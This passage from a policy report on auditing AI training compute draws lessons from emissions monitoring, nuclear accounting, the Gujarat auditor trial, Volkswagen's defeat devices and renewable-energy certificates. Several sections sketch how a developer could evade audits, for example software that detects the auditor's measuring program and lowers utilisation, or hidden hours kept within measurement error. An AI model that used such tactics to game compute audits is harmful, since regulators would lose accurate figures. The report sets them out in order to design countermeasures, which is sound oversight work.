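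| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | 47% |
| Under 80% | Any | Highest possible value | 60% |

For the longer gaps in the second and fourth rows, operators use the average of the hours before and after if it is higher.

The rule in the last row would give a developer a strong reason to keep its monitoring working. Suppose it used the same cluster for a shorter run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP but lost a quarter of its readings. It would have to count the missing hours as fully active at 60% utilisation, which would raise the compute counted for those hours from 2.25 × 10^24 to 3.75 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would then be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold.

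When an oxygen reading used to calculate a plant's heat input is missing, the harshest substitute is a low value, because less oxygen in the chimney implies that the plant burned more fuel. Operators therefore fill the gap with a low value. Similarly, a developer that subtracts recomputation from its total should assume the lowest believable share when it has no record of the actual amount.

Short gaps remain a weakness because a plant with an otherwise good record could switch off its monitor for a few hours when emissions were high and fill the gap with the lower values on either side. In the example run, a 5% allowance would cover 72 hours, or 720,000 accelerator-hours. An auditor should therefore check when the gaps occurred as well as how long they lasted.

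American power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 90% between 1990 and 2020. The cap on allowances, later regulations and a shift from coal to gas all contributed, as did emissions monitors, which gave companies trading allowances a common way to measure a ton of emissions. AI developers have no such common measure for training compute.

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, most operators calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel they burn and its carbon content, rather than measuring them in the chimney. The national authority must approve each site's monitoring plan, and an accredited verifier, whom the operator pays, checks the yearly report. The largest sites normally have to measure their main fuels to within 1.5%, while the European Commission allows a 30% margin for training compute. Fuel is easier to measure because suppliers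 already meter what they sell.

European operators that do use continuous monitors fill gaps in concentration readings with the average plus twice the standard deviation. If the example run's utilisation had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, the substitute value would be just under 45%. This rule is simpler than the American table, but it doesn't become harsher as a monitor becomes less reliable.

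An approved plan is the European feature that AI training most clearly lacks. Under the AI Act, a provider describes its method when it reports the result, so it could try several methods and choose the one with the lowest total. An auditor who received the method before the run could see whether the provider had changed it.

### Chinese readings compared with satellite data

At the end of 2013, China began requiring thousands of companies to publish hourly pollution readings. In July 2014, stricter limits took effect for existing coal plants. The limit for sulphur dioxide fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in "key regions" with severe pollution and large populations.

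Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared coal plants' SO2 readings with NASA satellite measurements. They had data on 256 plants in four provinces but used only 35 relatively isolated ones, because the satellite cannot separate emissions from neighbouring chimneys. Each of the 35 had at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres.

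| Area | Change in plants' readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 32.5% lower | 20.8% lower |
| Key regions | 50.9% lower | No significant change |

These changes are in logarithmic units, which exaggerate large falls, so the 50.9% figure corresponds to a fall of about 40%. The satellite also measures pollution from other sources, so its readings should fall by less than the plants' own readings. But if plants in the key regions had cut their emissions that much, the satellite should have detected some of the drop.

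Karplus and colleagues suspect that some plants falsified readings or left out bad ones. In the key regions, plants reported much better compliance after gaps in their data averaging 19 days. The plants could also have moved production to dirtier units without monitors. The key-region estimate rests on only 190 monthly observations, so the true fall in the plants' readings could have been close to zero. The comparison therefore justifies an inspection but does not prove fraud.

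Many plants also reported exceeding the new limit. In the key regions, the share of hours in which plants complied fell from 100% to about 50%. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was "far from universal" but may have increased where compliance was more difficult or expensive. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so a plant that expected to exceed it could risk a smaller penalty by falsifying its data.

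The AI Act avoids part of this problem because the maximum fine for supplying incorrect information is the same as for breaking a provider's other duties. An auditor should still check most closely where a developer has the most to gain from misreporting, such as when a reported total is just below a threshold. Training has no equivalent of the satellite, which works without the plant's cooperation. The electricity company's meter comes closest, but someone has to obtain the readings.

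### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Plant operators measure their material and keep the accounts, national authorities send reports to the agency, and its inspectors verify both. For each area of a plant, the operator regularly calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

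PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what arrived, Y is what left, and PE is the stock at the end. Suppose a fuel factory starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900. It should have 600 kilograms left. If the operator measures 598, the MUF is 2 kilograms.

That doesn't necessarily mean theft. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that measurement error keeps the result from being exactly zero even when nothing is missing. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.3% for uranium fuel factories, which is 6 kilograms for the 2,000 kilograms in the example. At sites that handle only whole items, such as most reactors, the MUF should be zero, and any difference needs an explanation.

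Plants that recover plutonium from used fuel have an expected uncertainty of 1% in their material balances. At a plant handling 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, that is 50 kilograms, and the agency assumes a bomb needs about 8 kilograms. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and some plants draw up balances much more often than once a year.

The agency also checks how accurately operators measure. Inspectors can ask an operator to measure a standard whose value the inspectors already know, or take samples to a laboratory. They also compare one site's record of what it shipped with the next site's record of what it received. If the first records 100 kilograms and the second 95, the operators of both sites have to explain the difference. Auditors could compare a cloud company's invoice with a developer's log in the same way.

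The International Atomic Energy Agency's system of nuclear records and inspections has had failures and successes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while its declared material was under inspection. This led to a 1997 agreement giving the agency wider access. In North Korea in 1992, samples of nuclear material contradicted the country's records, showing that it had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared.

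### Why computing hours are harder to balance

Accelerators are easy to account for in this way because inspectors can count them. If a site starts the year with 10,000, receives 300 and scraps 120, it should have 10,180 at the end. If inspectors find 10,130, someone has to explain the missing 50.

Accelerator-hours are different because they can't be stored, so the stock is zero at both the beginning and the end of the year. The developer could have used the 5.2 million unexplained hours in the site-level balance for a secret run or left the chips idle, and counting the 10,000 accelerators in the building wouldn't show which.

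After a training run, the developer can delete the resulting model, or copy it and remove the original. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who arrives a month late therefore needs records made during the run, whereas a nuclear inspector could still weigh the remaining material.

The activity meters that O'Gara and colleagues describe, built into each accelerator chip, would partly solve this. An electricity meter's reading keeps rising, so an inspector can calculate how much was used by subtracting the opening figure from the closing one. The chip meters would likewise give the inspector a total to divide among the developer's declared jobs.

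Frequent balances also help detect small omissions that repeat. In a 30-day month, the cluster can supply 7.2 million accelerator-hours. If the measurements have an error of 1%, a developer could hide 72,000 hours a month without being noticed. After a year, the hidden total would be 864,000 hours, about 3.5 times the 249,000 or so expected from independent monthly errors (72,000 times the square root of 12). A meter that always read low would produce the same pattern, so the inspector would have to check the calibration before accusing anyone.

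### Rules for a training log

A regulator of AI training could adapt the rules that have worked in other industries and avoid some of the known mistakes. The wording below is a starting point for a regulation or an auditor's contract.

| Problem | Possible wording | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Missing readings | "For any hour without a valid reading, the developer counts every allocated accelerator as active and uses the utilisation in the published substitution table." | US power plants |
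| Missing purpose | "Hours without a verified purpose count towards the largest model that the developer trained that month." | US power plants |
| Changing methods | "The auditor approves the measurement plan before the run. The developer logs any later change with the date and reason." | EU emissions trading |
| Dishonest software | "An independent laboratory tests the logging software before use. Its supplier cannot alter entries." | US truck logs and EU tachographs |
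| Tampering with meters | "An approved technician calibrates and seals each meter before the run, and replaces any broken seal within seven days." | EU tachographs |
| Altered entries | "A correction identifies the earlier entry. The original remains readable." | Nuclear accounting |
| Small repeated omissions | "The developer closes the balance every month and reports the running total of unexplained hours." | Nuclear accounting |
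| Pressure near a limit | "The auditor doubles the sample if the reported total is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP." | Chinese power plants |

The rule for missing purposes is the most severe because one unlabelled job could push an unrelated model over a threshold. The rule is still useful because a job's purpose is the hardest entry for outsiders to check. A regulator could let the developer remove the job's hours from the model's total if it produced the job's files and an auditor confirmed what the job did. Operators of American power plants can similarly use a lower substitute value if they prove that their pollution controls were working during the gap.

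The time periods need more adjustment. The sulphur dioxide table applies only after a monitor has collected 720 valid hours of data, or 30 days of continuous operation. Power plants run for decades, but 30 days would be half of the example run. A training regulator could base the substitute values on the cluster's previous runs. A new cluster has no previous runs, so its developer could use the 60% ceiling for any gaps until it had collected three days of valid readings.

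## How certificates and paid auditors have performed in other industries

Even a good log needs an auditor who will report what it shows. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and the best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, which can fine a plant or close it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator from 2009. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants kept the old system, and the researchers changed the rules for the rest:

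- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

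Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were above the limit.

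Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the limit. The new rules cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring better people.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

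The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the others had little to fear from an honest report. An AI developer might also do little to change if the European Commission received accurate figures but never acted on them.

Gujarat's old system had safeguards that people often propose for AI auditors. Audit teams had to renew their accreditation every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But hardly anyone checked the audits, so auditors had little reason to expect a ban.

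### Copying the trial with only a few developers

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, auditors who were paid more but not checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

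An AI scheme would have far fewer participants. The table assumes five large developers and four audit firms.

| Part of the trial | Gujarat | AI scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random, every year | Random, for about three years |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central fund | The same, funded by a levy |
| Repeat checks | 20% of readings | 20% of the sampled hours in every audit |
| Accuracy bonus | Based on a ranking of auditors | Based on a fixed error limit |

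The central fund is the easiest part to copy. The fee has to cover the full cost of the work, or auditors will be tempted to skip some of it.

Assignments should last longer than in Gujarat because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's scheduler, meters and software. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits for the same reason. With only four firms, the regulator should also stop auditors from selling other services to developers. Otherwise, a developer that did not choose its auditor could still reward leniency by buying those services.

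Repeating one audit in five would give only one repeat a year, too few to judge four firms. Repeating a fifth of every audit works better. For the example run's certificate, the auditor traced 598 accelerator-hours, so a second auditor would check about 120 of them. If the first auditor had invented 5% of the results, the second would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If the first had invented 1%, the chance would be about 70%.

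Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, the second auditor could not repeat the reading, so these checks would have to use records from sources other than the developer.

Auditors might also be more careful in a market with few firms, since each firm has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation works better in concentrated markets, but they argue from recent American history that reputation is not enough without oversight.

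### Volkswagen's emissions tests

An honest auditor can still certify a misleading result if the test differs from normal use. Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in Europe, a national authority must approve it, based partly on emissions tests of sample cars. Until 2017, each car was tested on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds.

Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise laboratory emissions tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. The cars ran their emission controls fully only during tests, and on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratories could therefore have measured everything correctly and still approved these cars.

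Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on public roads with portable equipment on board. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015.

The EU was already developing a test on ordinary roads, where traffic has no fixed pattern for software to recognise. It made the test compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, so a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to test cars already on sale, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

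A developer could exploit a measured sample of training in a similar way. Suppose the auditor of the example run measures utilisation for one hour to confirm it. If the developer's software detects the auditor's measuring program, it could insert short pauses that lower utilisation from 40% to 20%. The auditor would then calculate 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole run, just below the EU's threshold, even though the measurement was accurate for that hour.

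A sample hour can mislead even if no one cheats. In an hour with no restart, the run would use 12 megawatt-hours, including cooling. Multiplying that by the run's 1,440 hours gives 17.3 gigawatt-hours, about 7% more than the run used.

For a training run, the equivalent of a road test would be to choose hours at random from the whole run and use readings the meters collect continuously. The auditor should also compare any hour they watch with the hours before and after it. If the accelerators processed half as many tokens per second while the auditor was in the building, the developer would have to explain why.

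AI Energy Score is more exposed to this problem because developers of closed models run its standard test themselves. A developer could tune a model to use less energy on the test than it does when serving customers.

### Certificates for renewable electricity

Certificates for renewable electricity, called guarantees of origin in Europe, can also be accurate but misleading. A national registry issues one certificate for each megawatt-hour that a renewable power plant generates, and the owner can sell it separately from the electricity. To claim the electricity, a buyer asks the registry to cancel the certificate so that nobody else can use it.

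To cover the example run, the developer would cancel 16,100 certificates. These certificates would prove that renewable plants had generated 16.1 GWh and that no one else could claim it with the same certificates, but not that the plants were running when the accelerators were. *Delegated Regulation on a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), a paper from Eurelectric, an association whose members include certificate suppliers, describes certificates as tracking consumption independently of real-time physical flows.

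The matching rule can greatly change the result. Suppose the run took place in Germany and the developer bought certificates from solar farms for the same two months. The table uses a simplified case in which the farms produced steadily for 12 hours a day and nothing at night, while the accelerators ran 24 hours a day.

| Rule | Electricity counted as renewable | Reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
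| Certificates don't count | None | 5,600 tonnes |
| Certificates must match the total | 16.1 GWh | Zero |
| Certificates must match each hour | About 8 GWh | About 2,800 tonnes |

Hourly matching still doesn't show that the purchase caused anyone to generate more clean power. A hydroelectric dam built in 1970, for example, would have run anyway. At an illustrative price of €1 per certificate, the developer would pay €16,100, less than 0.1% of the run's computing cost. Such a small payment would rarely decide whether someone builds a wind farm.

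In 2014, Michael Gillenwater and two co-authors modelled the finances of American wind projects and concluded that voluntary sales of renewable energy certificates were unlikely to have changed developers' investment decisions. In 2022, Anders Bjørn and colleagues examined 115 companies that had reported a combined 31% fall in emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019. When they excluded the certificates, the fall was about 10%. For this calculation they assumed, without testing it, that the certificates had no effect on emissions.

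Buying from an older plant makes little difference if the plant would have produced the same amount of electricity anyway. Eurelectric objects to favouring new plants because electricity from older ones has the same climate benefit, which is true but doesn't show that buying it has the same effect.

Long-term contracts to buy a plant's output are more likely to add clean power, since they can help a developer finance a new project. Arthur Cox, a law firm, suggests this is why an EU draft exempted certificates obtained through such contracts from new limits on time and place. In Australia, the commission that makes the electricity market's rules (AEMC, 2026) recommended that data centres offset their consumption with certificates tied to new renewable generation.

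### The dispute over certificates in the EU's data-centre rating

The Commission's March 2026 draft of its data-centre rating would have tightened the rules for guarantees of origin. The electricity would have had to match the data centre's consumption in 15-minute periods and come from a fairly new plant in the same bidding zone, an area with a single wholesale price.

Finnish Energy (2026), an industry association, objected that national registries could not yet issue, cancel and verify 15-minute certificates, and that the rule would split one European market into thousands of small ones. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the rule would have applied only where such certificates were available (Argus Media, *EU draft sets granular GOO rules for data centres*, 2026).

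The non-profit Green Web Foundation (2026) pointed out that companies such as Flexidao already convert annual certificates into hourly ones. S&P Global's *Xpansiv ramps up hourly energy matching as tech giants demand stricter rules* (2026) describes growing demand from technology companies, though smaller buyers have trouble getting the data. Eurelectric wanted the rules to allow hourly certificates but not require them.

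The Commission weakened the rules in its July draft, which dropped time-matching from the basic measure and accepted certificates from any connected bidding zone, as Linklaters explains. The stricter measure, limited to new plants, would appear separately on the label. CBINEWS's *欧盟放宽数据中心排放评级规则，行业游说似乎比减排更有效* (2026) and ITdaily's *EU weakens climate rules for data centers* both relay a Financial Times report on the change. CBINEWS attributes it to pressure from companies and lobby groups worried about costs.

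The Commission published its final version in September. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, reports criticism from the news site EUobserver that a data centre running on coal or gas at night could still claim to be green by buying enough certificates over the year. Mereu says such a site could earn a high rating. In the July draft, however, the A-to-G grades covered only PUE and water, so certificates would have improved the energy figures printed beside the grades but not the grades.

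The Commission is now consulting on minimum standards that, Mereu reports, would require data centres to run entirely on renewable energy by 2030. If annual certificates count towards that requirement, a site supplied by a gas plant could meet it without changing its supply.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act has the same weakness. Data centres there must get half their electricity from renewable sources, and all of it from 2027, but only "on balance", as Kayser-Bril explains in *The murky mechanics of data centers' green electricity*. A certificate for a training run should therefore give the metered electricity and location-based emissions first, and list any cancelled guarantees of origin separately with their dates and places of production.

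### Oversight of financial auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it challenged the accounts.

In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. The act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt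 this requirement.

More than 20 years later, the board's inspectors still find many audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. This was true of 40% of the audits they inspected in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The four largest firms did better, at about 20% in 2024.

Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and an auditor with too little evidence may still reach the right conclusion, so the 39% figure is not the share of companies whose accounts were wrong. Without a comparison group like the one in Gujarat, nobody can say precisely how much the inspections have improved audits.

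Audit inspection results improved again in 2025, according to a PCAOB staff report covered in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) and *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results at the six largest firms.

Auditors may improve with experience. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB*, reports that among auditors of broker-dealers (firms that trade securities), deficiencies fell most at those that did many such audits. The first auditors of AI training will have no experience of auditing it, which is another reason to inspect their early work closely.

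A new standard for audit firms' own quality control is due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). The PCAOB's chairman plans to revise both that standard and the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). If the inspections change, later deficiency rates may not be comparable with earlier ones.

An overseer of AI auditors would also have too few audits to calculate a useful fault rate. If inspectors found serious faults in four out of ten audits, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Inspectors should therefore check every audit of a very large training run and publish the faults they find in each, leaving out trade secrets.

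### When certificates have been reliable

Certificates are most trustworthy when an independent party can repeat the measurement without warning. The engineers in Gujarat and the researchers in West Virginia both exposed misleading results this way. In Gujarat, accreditation and limits on auditors' tenure were not enough.

The auditor's income also has to be independent of the audit's result. A flat fee doesn't fully ensure this if the developer can hire a different auditor next time. According to the example run's certificate, the developer paid the auditor a fixed fee, so a cautious reader should give the certificate less weight than one from an auditor that a regulator assigned and paid.

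The measurement must cover what readers will use the certificate to claim. A laboratory test was weak evidence of how a car performed on the road, and a year's supply of green certificates is weak evidence that the electricity used at night was renewable. For a training run, this means taking readings throughout the run.

Finally, someone has to act on bad results. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution mainly where they faced severe penalties, and its auditors became more accurate when their work was checked and their pay came to depend on the results of those checks. Before relying on certificates for AI training, a regulator should publish what will happen to a developer whose figures are wrong and to an auditor who approves them.
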